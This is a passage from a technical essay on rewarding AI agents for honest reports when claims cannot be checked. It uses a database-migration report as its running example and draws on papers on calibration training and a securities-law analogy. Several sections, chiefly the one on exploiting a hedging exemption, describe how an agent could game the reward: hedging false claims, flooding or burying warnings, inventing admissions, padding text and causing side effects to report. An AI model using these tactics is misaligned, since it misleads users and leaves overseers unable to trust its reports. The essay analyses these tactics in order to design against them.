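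In a test of a different model, with 4 billion parameters, on competition math, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. That is a large loss, but an agent's reader would lose less from a hedge than from an abstention, because the reader still sees the claim.

A single model that adjusts to each reader's threshold would be more useful still, since someone migrating a payroll system wants more certainty than a hobbyist. Training one has proved difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in each prompt, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried something similar with random thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated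 Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their model hardly responded to the threshold and refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong guesses carried no penalty. For now, a developer would probably have to pick one threshold for everyone.

No threshold helps with the deletion notice, because the penalty for being wrong never applies when the checker can't reach a verdict. The agent will hedge however confident it is, and the reader will learn from the hedge only that the checker couldn't confirm the claim.

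### A stated probability

An agent can write "The nightly export has a 30% chance of failing," which is more precise than saying it "may" fail. If someone later runs the export, the checker can score that number with a proper scoring rule, which gives the agent its highest expected score when it states the probability it actually believes.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent actually believes the export has a 0.3 probability of failing.

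| Stated chance of failure | Penalty if the export fails | Penalty if it works | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

An agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating its actual credence. If its credence is p and it states x, its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Only the second term depends on x, and it is zero when x = p.

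An honest forecast still receives an average penalty of 0.21 here, while saying nothing receives none. If the agent can leave the forecast out, a plain Brier penalty discourages the warning just as the unverifiability penalty did. The designer could add 0.25 to the score of every settled forecast, so that an honest one would earn (p − 0.5)² on average, which is 0.04 in this case and never negative. But that would also reward the agent for forecasting things that everyone already knows. Requiring a probability for each item on a fixed list, such as every scheduled job that uses the database, would avoid both problems but would miss any risk that isn't on the list.

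A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the chance of settling a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. This condition can fail because side effects often go unnoticed until something breaks. Suppose monitoring records every failed export but only half of the successful ones, and an agent correctly gives each of 100 exports a 30% chance of failing. The checker would settle 30 failures and 35 successes. Failures would make up 46% of the settled cases, so the agent would score best by stating 46% instead of 30%.

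In the migration report, this exemption works for the claims about the export and the time zones, since a developer could test both. It does little for the claim about the deleted files. The agent can write "95% likely", but if no evidence ever appears, the estimate is never scored, so any other number would have had the same result.

### Waiting for the evidence

A stated probability needs a checker that can leave a claim undecided. The verifier in the robotics system *Gamma* can do this by returning a "defer" verdict. One of the system's models writes a text record of what the robot has done, and the verifier checks each new line against the camera images. In a simulated task, the model wrote that the robot had pressed the first button while the images still showed the button untouched. The verifier put the claim on a pending list, and the robot tried again. When the button disappeared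 under the gripper, the verifier accepted the claim and the robot moved on.

Without deferral, success on two button-pressing tasks fell from 84% to 57% and from 36% to 13%. None of the other 14 tasks lost as much as four points. The model tended to report a press when one usually happens, whether or not the images showed it. With deferral, if the evidence never arrives, the robot keeps following its previous instruction until it runs out of steps and the attempt fails.

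Deferral works for the robot because trying again is usually harmless. A warning held back until the evidence arrives would be useless, since the reader would learn about the export when it failed. The agent should give the warning at once, and developers should defer only the score. In a training sandbox, they could often shorten the wait by setting the clock forward and running the export immediately. They would still have to decide how to score a claim that is never settled. Scoring it zero exempts it permanently, while subtracting u only postpones the original penalty.

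### Training models to state their credence

A scoring rule is of little use if models can't learn from it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed that they can, at least on questions with known answers. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model gives an answer and a probability x that the answer is right. The reward is

y − (x − y)²,

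where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true credence p, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The first y matters because the Brier score alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. With an error of 0, answers given with 70% confidence would be right 70% of the time.

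| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar tests | Calibration error, six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the researchers' university, describes a reduction of up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but on the unfamiliar tests the error fell by a little over half, to 0.21, which is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

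*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their method, Reinforced Hesitation, scored higher than an RLCR-style model on competition math whenever wrong answers were penalized. A developer who knows in advance how serious errors will be may therefore do better with a fixed threshold than with stated probabilities.

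An agent's report contains many claims, and a reader couldn't tell from one probability for the whole report which claim to check. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state a probability for each step of a math solution. They derived their reward by rescaling Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule and averaging it over every threshold from 0 to 1. The result has the same form as RLCR's reward.

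They had the correct final answer but no labels for the individual steps, so they combined the step probabilities into one number and scored that. Multiplying the probabilities was too lenient, because a model could give each of ten steps in a wrong solution 80% and still get a suitably low product of 11%, even though each step looked fairly safe. If they used the lowest probability instead, the model would have to give a particular step 11% to get the same result.

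The researchers tested this on 100 very hard competition problems, using GPT-5 to judge each step. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct step had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The small model scored 62% before training, 74% after training with the product and 79% after training with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72%. Its calibration error was lower than the small model's (0.13 against 0.26), but mainly because it got 89% of its steps right and was confident about nearly all of them.

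These results suggest that the outcome of a whole task can teach a model which parts to doubt. In a migration, the final state of the database might teach the agent when to be unsure about time zones. It would not teach the agent to flag the deletion of files outside the project, because that deletion doesn't affect whether the migration succeeds.

### A separate field for doubts

Another design splits the report into a scored part and a field headed "Doubts and possible side effects", whose contents don't affect the task reward. The three warnings in the migration report would go in that field, while "All 42 tests pass" would stay in the scored part and earn 1. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the heading might also prompt agents to admit things they would leave out of free text.

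To keep the field out of the reward, the checker must skip it, and any grader that judges the whole report must not see it. Otherwise, that grader could mark the agent down for expressing doubt. Even then, GRPO would penalize the field when a migration fails, because it applies the penalty to every word of the attempt, including warnings that no grader read.

Developers can block that direct effect by masking, which means leaving chosen words out of the training update. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used masking in a method called CURE, which trains a model to be correct separately from training it to be confident when it should be. The model lists its claims and gives each one a probability before it writes an answer. Training has three stages:

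1. The model learns the format from examples and from rewards for relevant, verifiable claims that match its reasoning.
2. It compares pairs of outputs with the same claims but different probabilities, and learns to prefer the version whose probabilities fit the evidence better.
3. It earns 0.4 for each correct claim and loses 0.6 for each incorrect one, but this reward applies only to the words of the claims. The probabilities and the reasoning about them are masked.

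Liu and Wang separated the stages because joint training failed. When they combined correctness and the Brier score in a single GRPO reward, about 95% of the stated probabilities were above 0.9. As the model's claims improved, high confidence in everything became an easy way to score well. GRPO also compares whole answers, which differ much more in their claims than in how accurate their probabilities are. RLCR avoided this collapse, but it used one short answer per question, and an agent's report is more like the long answers on which joint training failed.

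On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual prompts, evidence supported 84.4% of CURE's claims, compared with the 77.1% that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported for their three-part reward. CURE gave a correct claim a higher probability than an incorrect one 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model and 62% for the best joint training. In biographies, CURE was much more accurate than the three-part reward (65.9% against 47.1%), but the original model's word probabilities separated right from wrong claims slightly better than CURE did and had lower calibration error.

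Two parts of CURE would need changing for agent reports. After training, CURE can drop claims whose probability falls below a chosen level before it writes the final answer. That removes doubtful claims from a biography, but it would also remove a warning about a 30% chance of failure. CURE's first stage also gives the whole output a lower reward if its claims aren't verifiable enough, which would bring back the unverifiability penalty.

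Effective masking protects good warnings in a separate field from one source of pressure, but it also means that reward can't teach the agent to fill in the field accurately, or at all. The agent must have learned to do that some other way. Changes elsewhere in the model can still alter what it writes there, and Feng and colleagues saw no clear benefit from shielding failure reports in their larger experiments.

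### An exemption for admissions

The designer could instead exempt only claims that make the agent's own work look worse, assuming that an agent has little reason to invent them. The checker would waive u for "I deleted two index files outside the project folder" and apply it to "Testing went well".

This rule exempts the deletion, the possible export failure and the doubt about time zones in the migration report, and deducts 0.2 for each of the two reassurances. The report scores 0.6, and the agent can raise that to 1 by dropping the reassurances, without using any special wording.

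The exemption can also give the agent a reason to speak up. When the checker had a 10% chance of settling the deletion notice, the notice scored −0.09 on average under the full penalty. With u waived, it scores 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09 on average. But the agent still gains only from admissions it considers more likely true than false, so it would also need to state a probability when reporting a 30% risk of a failed export.

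The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an admission. "The old export script was already broken" sounds like a warning, but it shifts the blame for a failure the agent may have caused. One reader might see "I skipped two slow tests" as carelessness, and another might see it as good judgment. The rule also penalizes true good news, since even a careful agent loses 0.2 for saying that no other service is affected.

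The theory behind the rule also depends on the speaker having something to lose by making an admission, which is often why people believe admissions. If an admission doesn't reduce an agent's reward, and the agent's graders and readers don't hold it against the agent, the agent has no more reason to avoid a false admission than a true one that the checker can't verify.

### Does calibration carry over to claims nobody can check?

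All the training methods above need a true answer, whether it's the solution to a puzzle, the final result of a calculation or a verdict based on web pages. Unverifiable claims have no such answer, so the hope is that a model trained to state honest probabilities for checkable claims will also do so for unverifiable ones. Mohamadi and colleagues list extending their method beyond exact verification as future work.

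CURE shows the risk of assigning a default probability to claims the checker can't settle. When preparing CURE's first training examples, Liu and Wang steered the probabilities of inconclusive claims toward about 0.5. That may be sensible for a model recalling facts about a stranger's life. But an agent that is 95% sure it deleted two files would learn to write 50% because the checker has no snapshot to confirm the deletion, so the number would no longer reflect the agent's own confidence.

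Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over to new subjects. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on six tests that the model hadn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on math, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but well above GPT-5's 0.10. It answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident. But its stated probabilities did become more informative. The chance that a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%.

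All of these tests had known answers. In the altered HotpotQA questions, the model lacked evidence and the grader knew the answer, whereas in the case of the deletion notice, the agent has evidence from reading the configuration file and the grader has none. Learning to be less confident when a paragraph is missing doesn't necessarily teach an agent to report accurately what only it has seen.

The tests also gave the model no obvious sign that its probabilities no longer counted. An agent that knows what the log contains may be able to tell which of its claims a checker can settle. Training could then teach it to be careful only with those claims, and calibration measured on the settled claims wouldn't reveal its carelessness with the rest.

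Developers could test for this by keeping full disk snapshots that neither the agent nor the training checker can see. They would train the agent to state probabilities for claims that can be checked against ordinary logs. They would then use the snapshots to find out how often side effects that can't be checked that way had happened when the agent called them 95% likely. If its calibration were much worse on those claims than on the checkable ones, an exemption for stated probabilities would protect numbers that readers shouldn't trust. The developers could then use the snapshots in some training runs too, so that the agent could learn from the true answers to claims like the deletion notice.

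## How could an agent exploit the exemption?

Exempting flagged claims removes the penalty on the deletion notice in the migration report, but an agent can also flag a boast or a claim it believes to be false. The table shows five ways to misuse the exemption. As before, a supported claim scores 1, a contradicted claim scores -1 and an unverifiable claim scores -0.2. With the exemption, every flagged claim scores 0.

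| What the agent does | Example | Reward without the exemption | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a claim it thinks only 10% likely | "The tests should pass" | −0.80 | 0 |
| Hedges its boasts | "Testing seems to have gone well, and no other service appears to be affected" | −0.40 | 0 |
| Floods the reader | 27 remote risks, such as "A future library update may break the build" | −5.40 | 0 |
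| Buries a serious warning | "Some index files may need rebuilding", as item 19 of 30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Invents an admission | "My script may have removed a cache file from the shared directory" | −0.20 | 0, or more if admissions earn a bonus |

The −0.80 assumes that, without an exemption, the checker reads "the tests should pass" as "all 42 tests pass" and settles it.

### Which claims move under the flag

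If flagging a claim carries no penalty, the agent earns more reward by flagging every claim that would lose reward on average if left unflagged. With the rewards above, these include every claim the agent thinks is more likely false than true. They also include every claim for which q, the chance that the checker settles it, is below one in six, however sure the agent is.

The exemption therefore undoes much of the penalty's benefit. An agent that hasn't run the tests can avoid the penalty by writing "testing seems to have gone well", which shrinks the advantage of running them and reporting the result from 1.2 points back to 1. The exemption also weakens the mismatch penalty. An agent that gives the tests a 10% chance of passing loses 0.8 points on average if it says that they pass, but nothing if it says that they should pass.

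Hedging every sentence is usually a mistake for the agent, because it gives up the reward for supported claims. A fully hedged report suggests that the designer set s to zero, or made c so large that only near-certain claims are worth stating. A harsh penalty similarly made the math model in *Honesty Is a Race* abstain.

The checker gives a flagged falsehood the same score as silence, so the agent has a reason to write one only if something else rewards it. Suppose a separate grader adds 0.1 for any sentence saying the tests went well, flagged or not. If the agent is 10% confident that the tests pass, the plain claim scores −0.7, silence scores 0 and "the tests should pass" scores 0.1. Halving the bonus for flagged sentences wouldn't remove the incentive, because 0.05 is still more than the score for silence.

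The designer could penalize each flag. A penalty above 0.1 would remove the flagged boast, but it would also apply to "the nightly export may fail", so it would be the unverifiability penalty under another name. A narrower repair is to withdraw the exemption when evidence the agent has already seen refutes the claim. If the log shows 41 passes and one failure, "the tests should pass" counts as contradicted, even with "should". The export warning stays exempt because the export hadn't run when the agent wrote the report. This repair closes the worst gap with little harm to honest agents, but it doesn't stop an agent from skipping the tests so that it can keep saying they should pass.

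### What a flag tells the reader

A flag is still useful if the reader knows the credence below which the agent uses it. Suppose the agent's credences are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the checker can determine whether every claim is true, the agent flags whatever it thinks is less than 50% likely. On average, 25% of the flagged claims are then true, compared with 75% of the unflagged ones. A reader who knows this can infer from the flagged claim "the tests should pass" that the tests will probably fail.

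The cutoff rises as the checker gets weaker. At q = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.90, so 45% of flagged claims are true. At q = 0 the agent flags every claim, and half are true, which is what the reader would have assumed without any flags.

A single report mixes these cases. The checker can easily settle a claim about test results, so a flag on one means the agent probably disbelieves it, but the checker almost never settles a claim about deleted files, so a flag there doesn't indicate how confident the agent is. If a report has equal numbers of claims with q = 1 and q = 0, 42% of the flagged ones are true. A reader who applies that average to every flag trusts "the tests should pass" too much and, if the agent is 95% sure about the deletion, trusts that claim far too little. To interpret the flags correctly, readers would need to know what the checker's records cover, and few readers of agent reports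 will know that.

Flagging a claim as uncertain doesn't protect anyone if the reader ignores the flag. If a developer merges a change as readily after reading "the tests should pass" as after reading "all 42 tests pass", the hedged claim does the same damage as a false report that they passed, but the agent avoids the penalty. This happened with the rebuilt plugin that "should start normally".

### Too many warnings

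With the earlier values, a reader gains 9 by acting on a true warning and loses 1 by acting on a false one. Three honest warnings, each with a 30% chance of being true, are worth 2 points each, or 6 in total. Now add 27 remote risks with a 1% chance each. Acting on one of those loses 0.9 on average, so acting on all 30 warnings loses 18.3. If the reader can't tell them apart, the best response is to ignore the whole list, as if the agent had said nothing. Adding only seven remote risks would be enough to have this effect.

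Exempting flagged claims from penalties lets an agent flood its report with them but doesn't reward it for doing so. A check meant to stop agents from omitting side effects can create that reward. Suppose a developer compares full disk snapshots with the report and deducts a point for each side effect the report doesn't mention. An agent can protect itself by mentioning everything that might conceivably have happened. The same check can also encourage agents to bury bad news. If another grader deducts 0.3 points from a report that opens with bad news, an agent that deleted files loses 0.3 points for saying so plainly at the start, 1 point for omitting it, and none for placing "some index files may need rebuilding" nineteenth in a list, as long as the snapshot check accepts that as a mention.

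A limit on the number of flagged items would make the agent choose which ones to include, and a required ranking would show which ones it put first. But an agent that found seven real problems and could flag only five would have to leave out two, and a ranking helps only if training rewards putting the serious items first. The check for unmentioned side effects could provide that reward by giving full credit only to a warning that names the affected files and appears near the top.

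### When admissions pay

Some designers may want to reward admissions of failure as well as exempt them, because agents can stop admitting failure during training if they aren't rewarded for it. Suppose each admission earns a bonus of a unless the checker contradicts it, in which case the agent loses c. If the checker has probability q of reaching a settled verdict, an invented admission earns (1 − q)a − qc on average. With c = 1 and q = 0.1, inventing an admission increases the agent's expected reward whenever a is above about 0.11. At a = 0.3, the admission about the imaginary cache file earns 0.17 on average.

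Rewarding only confirmed admissions removes that gain, but it also leaves the true deletion notice with almost no reward. It could also give an agent a reason to cause small, well-documented side effects and report them. For example, an agent could leave a stray file in the project folder and admit to it, which would produce a supported claim.

A proposal posted in February 2026, *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, addresses this problem in a related case. Some training tasks have flaws that let a model pass without doing the work. The proposal would let the model report the flaw and earn slightly more than a full pass, say 110%. Since a model might then report every task, each report must explain the flaw and include two nearly identical submissions that both look as if they should fail, one of which passes. A group of language-model judges examines the report, and a person confirms their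 verdict.

The safeguard against over-reporting relies on tasks whose status the developers already know. A small share would be tasks they confidently believe to be secure. A model that reported one of those as flawed would raise suspicion, and would then receive a large penalty or temporarily lose the right to report. Other tasks would contain a known flaw, and a model that exploited it instead of reporting it would be punished severely. A model that made an occasional honest mistake would be neither rewarded nor penalized. It would get the task again without the option to report it, and the judges would check whether it used the trick it had described.

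The idea's author says it is untested and might make models better at finding flaws to exploit. Its demonstration requirement doesn't work for the deletion notice, because the agent can't demonstrate anything without a snapshot, but its use of known cases does. Suppose developers keep hidden snapshots in 5% of training runs, give the 0.3 bonus for admissions that nobody contradicts, and deduct K when a snapshot refutes one. An agent that invents admissions averages 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × K, which is zero at K = 5.7. At that value, an honest agent that is 30% sure of a side effect still averages 0.09, because some of its admissions are true. A penalty on over-reporting can therefore discourage invented admissions without discouraging honest doubt, but only if the agent can't tell which runs have snapshots.

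### A captioning reward that counts hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is about describing images, but it directly tries to stop a model from raising its score by hedging. Like an agent report, a long caption makes many separate claims and can avoid errors by leaving things out. But the judge can check most of a caption's claims because the image is available.

The researchers taught Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model that reads images, to imitate captions written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each. In the simplest version, Gemini gave the whole caption a score from 0 to 10. Invented details quickly became rarer, but the captions got much shorter and missed more of what was in the picture. The effect was worse when Gemini scored captions without a reference caption. On a public captioning test, the average score fell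 from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one. The object-counting score fell from 44.1 to 37.0 with a reference and 31.1 without one.

The alternative reward has Gemini list the differences between the model's caption and the reference caption, check each one against the image and record who was wrong. The main version compares the two sides:

R = ½ − ½ × (E_model − E_reference)/(w_max × D).

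D is the number of differences, each E is a weighted count of errors, and w_max is the weight of the worst kind of error. Style errors have the lowest weight, omissions a middle one, and false statements the highest. The fraction stays between −1 and 1. A caption with no differences gets a neutral reward, so the model can't earn the full reward by giving the judge nothing to compare.

Changing the weights showed how directly the designer sets the balance between false statements and omissions. The researchers counted both on 160 images with captions written by people:

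| Weights for style, omission and falsehood | Invented details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The model left out more as the penalty for falsehoods grew, even though the penalty for omissions grew too. With the middle setting, its score on the public test rose to 71.5, so a reward that also penalizes omissions can reduce invention without the collapse into short captions. Omissions are harder to penalize in an agent report, because the judge has to know what is missing. Without the human captions, the researchers' evaluating judge found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also agreed less about omissions than about invented details. A checker looking for unreported side effects would have no picture to consult and often no reference report.

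Hedging has two separate penalties. The instructions to the judge count "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and tell it to accept ambiguity when the image itself is ambiguous. A program then counts hedging phrases and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × the number of hedges beyond the free quota).

The quota is one hedge for every 90 words, rounded down. One extra hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905, two by 0.819 and five by 0.607. The program looks for phrases such as "possibly", "seems", "might be", "around" and "hard to tell", and for some uses of "or".

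In a comparison with the middle weights, the counting penalty reduced hedging phrases from 1.75% of words to 0.89%, as intended. Accuracy changed little. Invented details went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80, while a separate measure of errors relative to Gemini's captions got somewhat worse, from 0.52 to 0.68. The remaining hedging is close to the quota, since a 250-word caption may contain two hedges without penalty and 0.89% of 250 words is about 2.2. This would be expected if the model had learned to use its full quota, although a single average can't prove it.

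### Can a hedge counter recognize honest doubt?

A judge instructed to check whether the evidence settles the question can, at least in principle, distinguish justified hedges from unjustified ones. The counting program penalizes "hard to tell" equally whether a sign is blurred or sharp. The published comparison doesn't show which of the hedges that disappeared were justified.

Past the quota, the program can reward a guess more than an honest hedge. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the two captions are equally good, so R is 0.5. One more false statement lowers R by 0.05, and one more excess hedge lowers it by 0.048. A model that is unsure about a detail then does better to state its guess flatly whenever the guess has more than about a 5% chance of being right. With five differences, the cutoff would be about 52%. With twenty, a false statement would lower R so little that guessing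 would always be better. The model could also leave the detail out, but omissions are penalized too.

An agent can raise its quota by writing more. Suppose a 120-word migration report contains three of the listed phrases, one in each honest warning. Its quota is one, so it has two excess hedges and keeps 82% of its reward. If the agent adds 150 words of accurate but useless detail about the project folder, the quota rises to three and the penalty disappears. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts repetition as an error, which rules out padding by repetition, but the agent can easily add true, non-repetitive filler from a command log. A quota tied to the number of substantive claims would be harder to inflate, though the agent could still split one claim into three.

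An agent could also avoid the listed words. "The tests should pass" contains none of the phrases the paper names, so the clearest evasion in the migration example would not count toward the quota, while "the export may fail" would. *ClaimDiff-RL* mentions the risk that models will hedge in ways the program misses. Copying the formula into a reward that can be negative, as the one for agent reports can, would create another problem. Multiplying −1 by 0.819 gives −0.819, so each extra hedge would raise a bad report's score.

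### Scoring a belief without teaching vagueness

A designer can score the agent's stated belief by what it rules out instead of by its word count. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* for agents that gather evidence in visual puzzles. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to answer. Before each action it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The simulator is programmed with the puzzle's rules, so it can compute exactly which answers the evidence still allows and how likely each one is.

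An obvious way to score the line is to assume it gives equal probability to every cup it names. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, weighted by each cup's true probability. For any cup the line leaves out, a large negative number replaces the logarithm. Sin and colleagues point out that this score punishes a list that is too short far more than one that is too long, so on its own it would teach the agent to hedge.

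Their published totals for one scene show by how much. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, so it is under cup 2 or cup 4. The totals fit a value of −50 for a missing answer and a weight of 0.1, which gives this breakdown:

| Stated belief | Log score | Score for the implied decision | Charge for cups already ruled out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
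| All four cups | −0.14 | 0 | −2.50 | −2.64 |
| Cup 4 only | −2.50 | −7.42 | 0 | −9.92 |

On the log score alone, listing every cup scores only 0.07 worse than the exact answer. An agent that suspects it misread the picture under cup 1 should add cup 1 to its list if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.8%.

The researchers made two additions. The first takes the decision a sensible player would make if the stated belief were correct and scores it against the real evidence. "Cup 4 only" implies answering now, which is a bad decision when the evidence is split evenly. "All four cups" implies lifting another cup, which is fine, so this addition doesn't discourage hedging while the evidence is incomplete. The second does, by penalizing the share of named cups that the evidence has already ruled out. Under this penalty, the agent should add cup 1 only if it sees at least about a 21% chance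 that it misread the picture.

In theory, this stopped the score from favoring vagueness, but scoring the belief didn't make the agents more successful. When Qwen3-VL-4B was trained on the same amount of data, adding the belief score to a score for the agent's actions changed accuracy from 35.3% to 35.9% on the kind of game used in training. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 21.7% and from 55.5% to 45.8%. Training on the belief score alone left the model no better than the untrained one on the familiar games and worse on the others. Accuracy on these puzzles doesn't measure honest reporting, however. Across three models and two benchmarks, the belief lines were exact more often with the belief score in five of six comparisons, though for at least one model those runs also differed in the amount of training data.

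The action score is the more useful part for agent reports. It gives almost no credit to an agent that answers too early, and it doesn't depend on the belief line, so the wording of a hedge can't raise it. Before training, models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient, even though they had just written several possible answers. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

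A developer could look for the same mismatch in a migration log. If an agent writes "I am not sure the time zones converted correctly" when one database query would have settled it, the agent has flagged a doubt instead of doing the work to resolve it. If it writes that it isn't sure what its script deleted, no query could have helped, because nobody had kept a snapshot. The doubt may be sincere in both cases, but only the first calls for a lower score. The penalty should be for skipping the query, because penalizing the statement of doubt would teach the agent to skip the query and not mention it.

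The penalty for ruled-out answers doesn't carry over from a puzzle simulator to a real migration, because it requires a complete list of possibilities and their exact probabilities, which a real migration lacks.

### A legal exemption for cautious forecasts

American securities law has had an exemption for flagged uncertainty since 1995. Investors had been suing companies when optimistic forecasts failed, and Congress wanted companies to keep making forecasts, so the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act created a "safe harbor". A company isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it comes with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could change the outcome. The law firm Paul Weiss (2010) explains that a forecast is also safe if it was immaterial, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

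A separate article from Paul Weiss quotes the congressional report on the act, which told courts to examine only the cautionary statement and not the speaker's state of mind. Read literally, the rule protects a company that disbelieves its own forecast, provided the warning beside it is good enough. An agent could exploit the exemption in the same way by writing "the tests should pass" when it doesn't believe they will.

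The exemption then depends on what makes a warning good enough. In *Asher v. Baxter International*, Judge Easterbrook (2004) complained that the word "meaningful" gave courts little guidance. Baxter, a maker of medical products, had forecast revenue growth in the "low teens" for 2002. When its second-quarter results disappointed investors, its shares fell from $43 to $32. Its annual report had warned of interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity, product testing and a dozen other risks.

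The court agreed with both sides that boilerplate fails the test and that a company needn't predict what actually goes wrong. Baxter's warnings weren't pure boilerplate, since they mentioned its own products. But Judge Easterbrook rejected the argument that naming the relevant business lines was enough, because a company could then use flooding, listing all of its business lines to escape liability "even if a precipice was in sight". The warnings had to cover the main risks that Baxter faced when it made the forecast. The court couldn't tell whether they did without seeing Baxter's internal documents, so it let the case go forward. It was suspicious that the warnings had stayed the same while Baxter closed two low-cost plants and lost more than $10 million to a sterility failure.

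*Slayton v. American Express*, decided by another appeals court in 2010, shows how weak the sanction can be. American Express had reported losses on bonds and related investments and said what it expected next. According to Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements*, the company used the same cautionary language in January and May 2001, although the May report disclosed a $182 million loss. The court found the language too vague to qualify. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, quotes the court's criticism that the company knew of a "major and specific risk" in its portfolio and didn't warn of it. American Express still won on a separate defense, in what the court called a close case, because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that it knew the statement was false.

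In *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor*, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2010) advised clients that "specific, robust and dynamic" warnings were the best protection. An agent trained with a checker that enforced the courts' standard would learn much the same lesson, and it might learn to write warnings that look specific and up to date.

Still, courts look at whether a company's warnings ever change, and this suggests a test for agents. Developers can run it more easily than judges, who usually see one company's warnings about one set of events. They can have an agent do the same migration a thousand times, with a planted fault in half of the runs, and compare the warnings. If "the nightly export may fail" appears in 95% of the reports with the fault and 94% of those without it, the sentence is boilerplate, however specific it sounds.

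Easterbrook also warned against requiring too much detail. He wrote that a more helpful caution might give a range, such as growth between 8% and 18%, or the probability of growth falling below 10%. He declined to require that, partly because excessive detail could "lead issuers to shut up" and partly because detailed disclosures would help a company's competitors. The second reason doesn't apply to agents. An agent isn't competing with the user whose database it has just migrated, so a designer can reasonably ask for more detail than the law does.

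The comparison fails in more important ways. The safe harbor covers statements about the future. It could protect "the nightly export may fail", but not statements about the deletion or the time-zone conversion, which had already happened. A company that loses the safe harbor isn't automatically liable, since the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, whereas an unverifiability penalty applies as soon as the checker returns its verdict. The *Asher* court also assumed that professional traders read the warnings and that the share price reflected them, so even investors who had read nothing benefited. Nobody reads an agent's report on the user's behalf, so a deletion notice that is nineteenth on a list of thirty protects the user only if they read that far.

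## How else can a claim be scored when it cannot be checked directly?

Exempting uncheckable claims stops the penalty on honest warnings, but it gives the agent no reason to write them and lets a dishonest agent avoid the penalty by making false claims that can't be checked. A designer can sometimes do better by basing the score on something connected to the claim, such as the evidence behind it, a thorough check of a few randomly chosen reports, a later complaint from someone who relied on it, or another agent's report on the same work.

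### Separating the evidence from the judgement

A warning such as "the nightly export may fail" usually rests on something the agent did or saw, which a command log can often confirm. A designer could require the agent to write this evidence and its judgement separately, and score only the evidence. In the migration report, the three warnings might become:

| Evidence that the log can confirm | Judgement that it can't |
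|---|---|
| "I renamed a column that the export script reads, and I did not test the export" | "The export may fail" |
| "The old database stores local times, and I compared no timestamps" | "Some times may be wrong" |
| "I ran a script that deletes index files in the shared directory, and a configuration file lists two there" | "The script deleted both" |

With s = 1, each row earns a point for its evidence, and the checker ignores the judgement. The agent now gains a point by reporting the deletion, where it would have lost 0.2 under the full penalty. A reader who knows about the renamed column can also assess the risk without trusting the agent.

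But true evidence can be irrelevant. An agent could list a hundred things it didn't test and earn a point for each, or attach a well-documented fact to an absurd judgement. The reward therefore needs to limit which evidence counts.

### Deciding in advance what evidence a task needs

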